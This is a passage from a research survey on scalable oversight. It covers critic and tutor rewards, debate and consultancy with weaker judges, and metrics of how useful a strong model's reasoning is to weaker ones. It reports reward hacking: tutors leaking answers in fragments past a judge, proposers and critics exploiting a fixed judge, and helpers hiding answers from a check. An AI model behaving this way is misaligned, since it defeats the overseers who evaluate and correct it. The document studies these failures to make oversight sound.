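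A critic that can't tell right drafts from wrong ones has to treat them all the same. Suppose 70% of drafts are right. When the critic recommends a revision, the actor corrects 30% of the wrong drafts and makes 30% of the right ones wrong.

| What the critic does | Correct final answers | Average correctness reward | Average repair reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses every draft | 70% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
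| Urges revision of every draft | 58% | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Urges revision of wrong drafts only | 79% | 0.79 | 0.23 |

A critic that can't tell right drafts from wrong ones learns to endorse every draft under the correctness reward and to demand changes to every draft under the repair reward. Both rewards are highest when the actor revises only the wrong drafts, but the critic has to learn to recognise those drafts from a reward that also depends on whether the actor understood the advice and carried it out. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, the critic got better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

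CTRL's results fit this explanation. Xie and colleagues scored, out of 100, how well their critic could tell passing programs from failing ones, accounting for both missed cases and false alarms. Supervised training, which used the test results, raised the score from 61.2 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning on revisions then raised it only to 69.1.

Critique-RL rewards judgement directly. In its first stage, the critic gives a verdict on the draft and earns 1 if the verdict matches the ground truth. The actor doesn't revise anything. In the second stage, the training algorithm maximises

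correct(revised answer) + 0.2 × correct(verdict) − β × KL

where each "correct" is 1 or 0, and the KL term penalises the critic for drifting from the model that came out of the first stage. The critic can then learn to give useful advice without losing its ability to judge.

The actor and critic start from the same base model, so neither is clearly stronger. With Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-RL raised average accuracy over the actor alone by 9.02 percentage points on the three datasets used in training and by 5.70 points on two others. A critic trained with CTRL's reinforcement-learning method raised it by 5.13 and 3.25 points on the same datasets, so less than half of Critique-RL's gain comes from its additions to the reward.

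Having two separate stages makes only a small difference. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.6% on competition mathematics with both stages and 47.6% without the first. Dropping the judgement reward and the KL penalty from the second stage gave 47.3%.

A second attempt can raise accuracy even if the critique is useless. To control for this, Xi and colleagues compared cycles of draft, critique and revision with independent attempts by the actor, allowing three attempts per cycle and taking the most common answer from each method. The cycles were still the better use of computation.

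### Explanations that a student can follow

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) trains a teacher that sees both a question and its solution and writes the reasoning that connects them. The teacher's reward is higher when its student is more likely to write the correct solution after reading that reasoning.

Let p_S be the student's probabilities and p_T the teacher's. The reward has two terms:

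- *Understanding* is the average of ln p_S over the words of the solution, plus α times the lowest value for any of those words. The student has the question and the explanation in front of it.
- *Surprise* is the average of KL(p_T ‖ p_S) over the words of the explanation, plus α times the highest value for any of those words. The teacher has the question and solution in front of it, while the student has only the question and the explanation so far.

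The teacher's reward is understanding − λ × surprise.

If the reward contained only the understanding term, the teacher could copy the solution into its explanation. In the problem where a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, the total is 168. If the explanation opens with "The answer is", the teacher might give "168" a probability of 0.9 because it has seen the solution, while the student gives it 0.001. Treating all other words as a single alternative, the divergence between their predictions is about 5.9. If the explanation first works out 3 × 42 = 126 and then writes "42 + 126 =", the student might give "168" a probability of 0.95, and the divergence falls to about 0.02. The explanation can therefore state the answer without a large divergence penalty only after its earlier steps have made the answer predictable to the student.

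If the reward contained only the surprise term, the teacher could get a high reward by restating the question or writing other things the student would expect. The understanding term discourages this, because such text doesn't make the solution more likely.

The lowest and highest values keep the teacher from hiding a difficult step in an average. Suppose a solution has four words. After one explanation, the student assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. After another, it assigns each word 0.29. The average log probability is about −1.2 in both cases, but the lowest is −4.6 for the first explanation and −1.2 for the second. Similarly, a teacher could lower the average surprise by surrounding one unexplained leap with many easy sentences, but this wouldn't reduce the highest surprise.

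Cetin and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 as both teacher and student, so the teacher's advantage is having the solution rather than being better at solving problems. After training the teacher, they fine-tuned new students on its explanations of about 17,000 problems. They then tested the students without help on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

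Fine-tuning on the teacher's explanations raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 39.2% to 49.5%, while fine-tuning on an existing dataset of edited reasoning from much larger models raised it to 46.6%. A 32-billion-parameter student averaged 73.2% with the teacher's explanations and 71.5% with the existing data. The differences between datasets are small. On one of the mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter students differed by one problem out of 30.

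These results show that the explanations make good training material, not that they make a reader better at checking answers. The reward also relies on the solution being correct. If the experimenter supplied a wrong solution, both terms would be higher for an explanation that led the student to it by plausible steps.

### Giving the answer away

A helper that can solve the problem often earns the most by stating the answer, which leaves it no reason to learn to explain.

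Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, penalise such leaks. They trained a tutor, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, to guide a simulated student, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, through mathematics problems. They chose problems that the student could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student attempts the problem several times. A judge model checks whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether its guidance was helpful. The tutor's reward is

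share of the student's attempts that succeed − λ × (1 if the judge objects, 0 if it doesn't)

Suppose hints would bring the student to 40% and stating the answer would bring it to 100%. With λ = 0.5, the tutor earns 0.40 for hints and 0.50 for leaking the answer, so it does better by leaking. With λ = 0.75, leaking earns only 0.25. Once λ reaches 1, a leak that the judge notices can never earn more than an acceptable conversation.

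The table shows the results on 500 test problems. The gain is the student's success rate after the conversation minus its rate before, in percentage points. The model that decided which conversations contained leaks was from a different family than the training judge.

| Tutor | Student's gain | Conversations with a leak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
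| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, not trained as a tutor | 38.7 | 61.0 |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave the answer away in nearly nine out of ten conversations. A penalty of 0.5 prevented most of these leaks and reduced the student's gain by only about five points. Higher penalties generally reduced the gain further, though the figures vary enough that neighbouring rows may differ by chance. The much larger model helped the student most, but it leaked the answer in most conversations even though its prompt asked it to tutor.

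How well the penalty works depends on how accurate the judge is. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors trained with a low penalty sometimes gave away the answer in pieces, for example by asking the student "2+3=?" at the last step. The study also tested only one simulated student and no real ones.

The proposal is to measure whether B's comments let a still weaker model, C, solve the problem, rather than rely on the judge's opinion. One way to turn this measurement into a reward is to subtract C's uplift from A's. The success rates below are invented for illustration.

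| B's comment | A's success | C's success | A's uplift minus C's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5% | – |
| A hint at A's level | 70% | 10% | 0.25 |
| The answer | 100% | 95% | −0.30 |
| A full and very clear explanation | 80% | 40% | 0.05 |

This check could catch an answer given in fragments that a judge overlooks, if C can put the fragments together. But it also penalises clear explanations, because they help weak readers too. A tutor may be right to withhold such an explanation so that the student does the work, but training for oversight is meant to produce explanations that even a weak reader can follow. The helper could also get round the check by hiding the answer behind a calculation that A can do and C can't. The leak penalty has been tested in experiments like those of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, while the check with C is still only an idea.

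Testing the same student on a different problem would avoid penalizing clear explanations. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that real learning shows when a student later applies what it learned elsewhere. A simple approximation would be to change the numbers in the problem after the conversation. The student would then succeed if it had understood the method, but not if it had only been told "168".

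### Stronger helpers and weaker recipients

Two studies used a helper that was clearly stronger than the model it helped. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a teacher to finish solutions that a weaker student had begun. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a strong model when a weaker one could finish the strong model's solutions. The table compares the models each study used in training, with sizes in billions of parameters.

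| Study | Helper | Model it helps | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WST* | 0.5 or 1.5 | 7 or 8 | The model being helped |
| Xie and colleagues | 32 | 32 | Equal at the start |
| Xi and colleagues | 3 or 7 | 3 or 7, same as the helper | Equal at the start |
| Cetin and colleagues | 7, with the solution | 7 | Equal, apart from the solution |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | 7 | 8 | Probably the helper, at mathematics |
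| Ma and colleagues | 4 | 1.7 | The helper |
| Lee and colleagues | 7 | 3 or 1.5 | The helper |

A model's size is only a rough guide to its strength. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor slightly smaller than its student, but when Lee and colleagues tested the same two models on MATH-500, the tutor's model had an average accuracy of 71.0% and the student's 24.8%. The student's model reached 60.8% when its most common answer out of 64 was scored, so the single-answer figure may exaggerate the gap.

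Ma and colleagues started from a problem with *on-policy distillation*, in which a student writes its own solutions and a teacher rates every word. The student learns to make a word more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. But a teacher that solves problems well from scratch can do much worse when continuing a student's partial, possibly mistaken attempt, so its ratings of the student's words may be misleading.

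They therefore cut off the student's solutions partway and trained the teacher to continue from there. The teacher couldn't delete anything, so it had to detect any error and correct it in the text it added. It received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct. They then froze the teacher and used it to train students. The teacher took over briefly at points where it would stop to reconsider and the student wouldn't, and it also rated every word.

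The 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 47.65% over eight mathematics benchmarks, 8.28 points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation. The best competing method, which also lets the teacher take over, reached 45.35%, so the 2.30-point difference is the better estimate of what the teacher's preparation added. The same teacher also raised the score of a 0.6-billion-parameter student, whose attempts it had never seen, by 1.15 points more than the best competing method did.

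This reward doesn't depend on the student's performance. The teacher learns from the student's mistakes, but it is rewarded for getting the answer right itself, so a continuation the student can't follow gets the same reward as one it can.

Lee and colleagues do reward the strong model for what the weaker one achieves. The strong model writes a full solution, and the experimenter cuts it at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length. A frozen weaker model, the *receiver*, continues from there. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the strong model earns

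0.1 × correct(its own answer) + 1.0 × correct(the receiver's answer)

This reward is absolute rather than measured against how the receiver does alone, so it is also given for problems that the receiver could have solved without help. As with *WST*, this doesn't affect comparisons within a GRPO group. The receiver gets only one attempt, which makes the reward noisy.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, the strong model's solutions became easier for the receiver to complete at every cut-off point, from 10% of the solution to 90%. Ordinary training for correct answers also made solutions easier to complete at first, but they became harder to complete later in training, even though accuracy held steady. A model can therefore keep answering correctly while its reasoning becomes less useful to a weaker model.

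The strong model didn't lose accuracy in the main experiment. It averaged 77.0% on MATH-500, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. That difference is too small to mean much, since another table in the same paper lists ordinary training at 76.8%. The gain was larger when the model answered each problem 64 times and only the most common answer counted. On that measure it scored 84.2%, compared with 82.2% for ordinary training, and on harder competition problems it scored 67.5%, compared with 61.7%.

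The results depended on the choice of models. When Lee and colleagues trained a Qwen model with a Llama receiver, average accuracy was 74.0%, lower than with ordinary training, although a Qwen receiver of half the size gave 77.6%. A Llama model trained with a smaller Llama receiver averaged 45.0%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training, but it did better than ordinary training when the most common of 64 answers was scored. Rewarding a model for helping a weaker one can therefore reduce its accuracy on single answers, a loss similar to the legibility tax.

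The reward also contains no penalty for leaks, and a solution that stated the answer within the first 30% of its length would give it to the receiver every time. Leaking is harder for the strong model than for a teacher that starts with the solution, because the strong model has to work out the answer first. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, describe a way to check for leaks. They find where the correct answer first appears in a model's reasoning and measure how much the text before it helps a weaker model. They suggest using a weaker model's success as a training signal, as Lee and colleagues did, but point out that the earlier work didn't show any effect on legibility. Lee and colleagues tested whether the receiver could finish a solution, but not whether it could tell a right solution from a wrong one.

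## When does a second strong model help a weaker judge?

A weaker model, the judge, has to tell right answers from wrong ones and can take advice from one strong model or two. In *consultancy*, one strong model argues for an answer, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In *debate*, two strong models can disagree in front of the judge. Neither protocol needs ground truth for its reward, because a strong model can get a higher reward when the judge sides with it.

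Consultancy resembles RLHF because the evaluator sees output only from the model being rewarded. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant an answer at random, so it argues for a wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant defends its own answer, which is closer to normal use.

### Why an opponent might help

A consultant rewarded when the judge agrees with it has no reason to mention a flaw in its own case. For example, the sneaky solution to the problem about Shawna's father multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three. A consultant can truthfully defend every calculation, but an opponent only has to point out the words "three times" in the problem. The judge can then check one sentence instead of searching the whole solution for a mistake.

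*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to debate each other in a zero-sum game, in which one side wins what the other loses. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. OpenAI explains the idea with an agent that recommends Alaska for a holiday. The traveller can't easily check that nowhere else is better, but can check a specific objection from the second agent, such as that the flights cost more than the budget. If the first agent disputes the price, the debate narrows until it reaches a claim simple enough to judge directly.

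Debate helps a weaker judge only if refuting a false claim is easier than defending it, which isn't always true. Suppose two models debate whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, and it isn't. The honest debater can establish this with a fast test, but the test doesn't reveal the number's factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime and splits this claim into many smaller ones, each stating that a certain range contains no factor. At least one of them is false, but the honest debater can't show the judge which one without factoring the number, and that may be beyond both models. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

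*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) responds by changing what the honest side has to do. One model, the prover, splits the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true and doesn't have to name the false one. If one of 1,000 parts is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each part 99.9%. The prover can't gain by disputing these estimates, because it can't find the false part either. But the estimates imply one false part on average, so an argument that needs all 1,000 parts to be true shouldn't convince the judge.

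However, the guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions still hold when these probabilities are slightly wrong, and a long valid proof may not meet this condition. The incentives may also fail in practice. Guan and Hou trained language models on this protocol with long reading tasks and, in *When Debate Fails*, report misaligned incentives even though they had designed the rewards to match the theory.

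### Missing information and missing ability

Two studies from 2024 tested debate with language models as judges and got different results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used reading questions from QuALITY. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Model judges chose correctly between two answers 76% of the time after a debate, more often than after consultancy.

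*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added problems in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images, where the judge could see the whole problem and its only disadvantage was being a weaker model. Debate still beat consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random, but the gains were smaller, and debate didn't reliably beat a judge that answered without help.

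A debater who quotes a hidden story gives the judge evidence it couldn't otherwise get. The first result shows that debate can give a judge missing information, but not that it helps a judge follow reasoning beyond its ability. Both gaps matter for oversight, because an overseer may lack the time to read everything a model has read, or may be unable to follow the argument even with more time.

### Training debaters to win

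Neither study trained its debaters. An earlier attempt at training, which Radhakrishnan described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had not significantly improved the judge's accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did improve it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to debate QuALITY questions before a judge that couldn't see the story. A debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side at the end of the debate, so it was rewarded only for being convincing.

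The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time before any consultancy training, even though half of the consultants argued for a wrong answer. Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on human verdicts to make it more sceptical and better calibrated, then left it unchanged while the debaters trained.

As the debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained with the same kind of reward also became more convincing, but the judge was no more accurate with them than with untrained consultants. The table shows average accuracy over the stages of training.

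| What the judge reads | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68 |
| Two consultants in separate transcripts, with the verdicts averaged | 72 |
| Two consultants in one transcript, neither of whom sees the other's case | 75 |
| Debate | 77 |

Most of the nine-point difference between the first and last rows comes from the judge reading both sides. Letting the debaters answer each other adds at most two points, and single-turn debates, in which neither could reply, gave the same accuracy as two-turn debates. So the opponent helped mainly by supplying evidence for the other answer, which differs from the benefit Irving and colleagues had in mind.

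Training against an opponent changed how the models argued. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start of training. The trained consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

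The experiment covers only one kind of task, and the debaters' advantage was access to the story. An 8-billion-parameter model was probably worse at reasoning than GPT-4 Turbo.

### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, removed that advantage by showing the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer. A *proposer* writes the answer, and a *critic*, a second copy of the same strong model, reads it and independently agrees or disagrees. Both then argue their positions over two rounds, and the judge labels the answer right or wrong. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same answer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues prompted existing models for all these roles and didn't train any of them.

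The experiments used five pairs of debater and judge. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, and two on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid.

Accuracy would flatter a judge that accepts everything. If 60.8% of the answers are right, for example, such a judge is 60.8% accurate without checking anything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used *macro-F1*. The F1 score for one label is

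2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the answers deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "right" and "wrong". The judge that accepts everything gets 75.6 for the first and 0 for the second, so its macro-F1 is 37.8 out of 100.

Their follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, lists the judges' scores with different amounts of help.

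| Debater / judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

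Debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in the first three pairs. It made no detectable difference in the other two, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 for the smaller Qwen pair.

In all three successful pairs, one critique did about as well as the full debate, and the two formats led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Extra text from the proposer's side doesn't have the same effect. On code, giving the judge two independent consultants produced no clear gain for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

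A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. Consultancy makes a judge accept more answers as right, which lowers macro-F1 even if the judge is guessing. For the larger Qwen pair on code, Elasky and colleagues calculated the macro-F1 of a judge that guesses but accepts answers as often as the real judge did. It was 49.8 for debate and 48.7 for consultancy, so the bias explains about one point of debate's 14-point lead. Debate also raised plain accuracy, by 7.6 points for this pair, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Claude.

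### When the critique helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if two conditions hold. The critic must be better at classifying answers than the judge is from the answer alone. The judge must also treat the critic's statements as claims to check, not as testimony to summarise.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at classifying. It was slightly worse for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points better for the smaller Qwen pair. A more obvious measure, how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them, didn't distinguish the successful pairs from the others, because every debater was better at checking.

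A further test supports the first condition. The researchers kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. Consultancy then scored 80.5 and debate 83.7, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The debate score hardly changed, but the better judge needed less help and scored higher under consultancy. A simpler prompt for the original judge had a similar effect, cutting the gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate for this pair.

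For the second condition, the researchers measured how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairs, the rate was 78–100% in every format. For gpt-oss, it fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and for the smaller Qwen pair, it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These are also the two pairs that fail the first condition, so the experiment can't show that checking matters separately. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule, especially since the critic and judge in each come from the same developer and may have similar blind spots.

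Even the successful judges may have contributed little. When they had a critique to read, their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often just approved the critic's opinion, although its prompt told it to check. A judge can defer to the critic in this way even when it writes out a derivation.

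If so, a developer could skip the judge and use the critic's verdict. A weaker judge is useful because people may trust it when they can't trust the critic. This experiment couldn't test that protection because its critics had no incentive to mislead anyone. The same commenter called the protocol a "scaffolded grader" and argued that oversight research needs the adversarial version.

The follow-up post adds three model pairs on difficult mathematics problems, two of which did better with debate than with consultancy. For gpt-oss, the judge scored 74.6 with debate and 68.2 with consultancy, but 75.0 when it saw only the answer, so debate only avoided the harm done by the consultant's one-sided defence. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored 64.1 with the answer alone, 53.5 with consultancy and 69.0 with debate, so two-thirds of debate's 15.5-point lead over consultancy comes from avoiding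 the same harm. The judge's score on the answer alone is therefore a better baseline than consultancy for deciding whether a critic is worth adding.

Giving each debater a fixed side may make a weaker judge less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about science and technology and another defended a false one. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Human judges in the same study became more accurate.

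### What the verdicts would be worth as rewards

Each protocol turns the judge's verdict into a different reward. Let r be the judge's confidence in an answer, or the share of its votes that accept it.

| Protocol | Reward |
|---|---|
| Consultancy | r for the consultant |
| Debate between two assigned answers | r for one debater, 1 − r for the other |
| Proposer against an opposing critic | r for the proposer, 1 − r for the critic |
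| Proposer with a critic that may agree (planned by Elasky and colleagues) | A gain for one and a loss for the other when they disagree; nothing when they agree, except a loss for both if both are wrong |

The proposer's reward is the same in the first and third rows, so a critic can improve the proposer's training only by making r more accurate. In the three successful pairs, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judges rejected about as many right answers as before. These figures appear to be shares of all verdicts, so the drop as a share of wrong answers is much larger. For the larger Qwen pair on code, 73.7% of the answers were right, and the judge accepted 86.4% of all answers after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. Combined with the macro-F1 scores, these rates imply roughly the following for every 1,000 answers.

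| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 702 | 703 |
| Right answers rejected | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 162 | 87 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 101 | 176 |

With consultancy, a right answer earns the reward 95% of the time and a wrong one 62% of the time. With debate, a wrong answer still earns it 33% of the time, but the gap between right and wrong answers, which training acts on, grows from about 34 percentage points to 62. The simpler prompt would make this improvement smaller.

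These numbers describe answers from a fixed model, and the judge may do worse once the proposer trains against it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both proposer and critic. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. It voted eight times on each answer. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used ground truth only to measure the results.

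Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then declined as the proposer learned to exploit the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true labels reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true labels. The gain at the peak is small. The stability afterwards matters more, because a developer without true labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

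One critique was enough for labelling fixed answers, but further rounds may help more in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. Letting the proposer reply to the critic then kept the judge accurate for longer. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by sampling many outputs and keeping those that did best with the judge. Longer debates reduced over-fitting to the judge where this selection caused it. Selecting the critic's outputs as well as the proposer's made little difference.

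The reward 1 − r doesn't make the critic help the judge, because the critic is also rewarded for getting right answers rejected. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words because long critiques won almost every debate in early runs. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a critic with a similar reward, and it learned to condemn every proposal in harsh language. The judge rejected more and more right answers. The proposer still became more accurate than one trained by consultancy, perhaps because its better answers kept a slight advantage even when the judge rejected most of them.

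An experimenter with ground truth can instead reward the critic whenever the judge reaches the true verdict. If six of eight votes accept a right answer, the critic receives 0.75 instead of 0.25. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried this with a frozen proposer, and the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned well when they rewarded it for giving the correct verdict itself. It could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers but had trouble persuading the judge. They suspect the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or the judge rarely changed its mind.

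## How can the usefulness of the strong model's insights be measured?

The direct measure of a strong model's usefulness is uplift, the stand-in's performance with help minus its performance without it. The strong model's own accuracy doesn't show how much it helps, because a critic can recognise wrong answers and still fail to convince a judge. But a stand-in can also score higher with help for reasons that have little to do with understanding what the strong model wrote.

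### What to compare uplift with

Suppose a stand-in answers 100 questions with two options each. The helper is right on 80 and wrong on 20. The table shows how many the stand-in gets right under each of two invented styles of help.

| | Helper right (80 questions) | Helper wrong (20 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in alone | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Stand-in that copies the helper | 80 | 0 | 80 |
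| Stand-in with a confident summary | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Stand-in with the full working | 64 | 16 | 80 |

Both styles of help give an uplift of 20 points. But when the helper is wrong, the summary leads the stand-in to give up most of its own correct answers, while the working helps it find more correct ones. If a later helper were wrong about 60 of 100 questions, and the stand-in responded to good and bad advice at the same rates as before, it would get 38 + 12 = 50 right with summaries, which is fewer than it gets alone, and still get 80 right with the working.

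Experimenters should therefore report uplift separately for cases where the helper is right and cases where it is wrong. Measuring uplift in the wrong cases takes more data, because a good helper makes few mistakes. If the helper is 95% accurate, it takes 400 questions to collect 20 errors, unless the experimenter plants some errors.

The helper alone also scores 80 here, so keeping the stand-in does not improve accuracy. Similarly, the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested scored within a few points of the critic they read. When the help is a hint or a critique, it may not state an answer for the stand-in to copy. The experimenter can then check whether the help still reveals the answer by showing it to the stand-in without the question and seeing whether the stand-in can name the answer.

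Extra material can also change results regardless of its content, so another control is to give help of the same length with no useful content. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained small networks to predict how a larger model would classify film reviews. As explanations, they marked a tenth of the words in each training review. With 4,000 reviews, one type of network reached 71.1% accuracy with no marks, 75.8% with marks on random words, and 78.1% with marks on the words the larger model attended to most. The gain from random marks wasn't statistically significant, but without this control, readers would have credited all seven points to the explanations.

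*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) compared a student model's accuracy when it reasoned from a teacher's explanations with its accuracy when it reasoned from its own. This is a stricter baseline than the student's answers without explanations. On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, a small student scored 58% with its own explanations and up to 63% with a larger model's. When the smaller model taught the larger one, accuracy fell.

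They also measured usefulness on single questions, as the student's probability for the correct answer with the teacher's explanation minus its probability with its own explanation. The five-point average combined large gains and large losses. The student scored 76% when the teacher explained only the fifth of the questions with the highest measured usefulness, 81% with the best selection, and 63% when the teacher explained every question. The drop from 81% to 63% shows how much harm the other explanations did. The 81% is not an estimate of what a teacher could achieve in practice, because choosing the questions this way requires the correct answers and the student's actual probabilities.

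A teacher that had to predict its effect from a few examples of the student's behaviour reached 71%. Saha and colleagues also tried the prediction without ground truth, treating the teacher's answers as correct. This still helped somewhat, but it has the same flaw as rewarding convincingness, because it counts it as a success when the teacher persuades the student of a mistake.

### Transfer utility

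A complete solution usually ends with the answer, so a weak model that reaches the same answer after reading it may only have copied the last line. Roytburg and colleagues instead measure how early a strong model's reasoning becomes useful. They take its *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before its final answer, and give a weak model the problem with the first three sentences of the trace, then the first six, and so on to the end. The weak model continues from each point to an answer, which they mark right or wrong. Because traces differ in length, they convert each position to a percentage of the trace and group these into 50 bins.

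They calculate two scores from these results. Let μ(x) be the share of traces for which the weak model answers correctly after reading the first x%. With N bins,

first-order transfer utility = (1/N) × [μ(x₁) + … + μ(x_N)]

This is the weak model's average accuracy along the trace. For the other score, let h(x) be the share of traces on which the weak model's first correct answer comes at x, excluding traces on which it never answers correctly.

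second-order transfer utility = −[h(x₁) ln h(x₁) + … + h(x_N) ln h(x_N)] / ln N

The numerator is the entropy of the point of first success. It is zero if all first successes fall in the same bin and highest if they are spread evenly across the bins. Dividing by ln N puts the score between 0 and 1. The researchers average both scores over the weak models.

Suppose there are only five bins, and four strong models write five traces each. Once the weak model gets a problem right, it stays right.

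| Strong model | Share of trace read at first success (%) | μ in each bin | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Q | 40, 40, 60, 60, 100 | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| R | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| S | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

For Q, the nonzero values of h are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The entropy is about 1.05 (0.37 + 0.37 + 0.32, with each term rounded), and dividing it by ln 5 ≈ 1.61 gives 0.66.

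R might be a model that opens every trace with the answer. It gets a perfect first-order score, and the second-order score is meant to detect this behavior. But the second-order score pools all the traces, so a model that gives the whole answer at once, at a different point in each trace, would score 1.00, the same as P. A high second-order score therefore doesn't show that any single trace develops step by step.

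Neither score measures uplift, because both leave out how well the weak model does without a trace. Subtracting that baseline would show how much the strong models help, though it wouldn't change the ranking of strong models scored on the same problems. On their own, the two main weak models each solved about 21% of MATH, a set of competition problems. With the least useful traces they reached 34%, so a large part of that score may not be due to the traces.

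### Accuracy and usefulness

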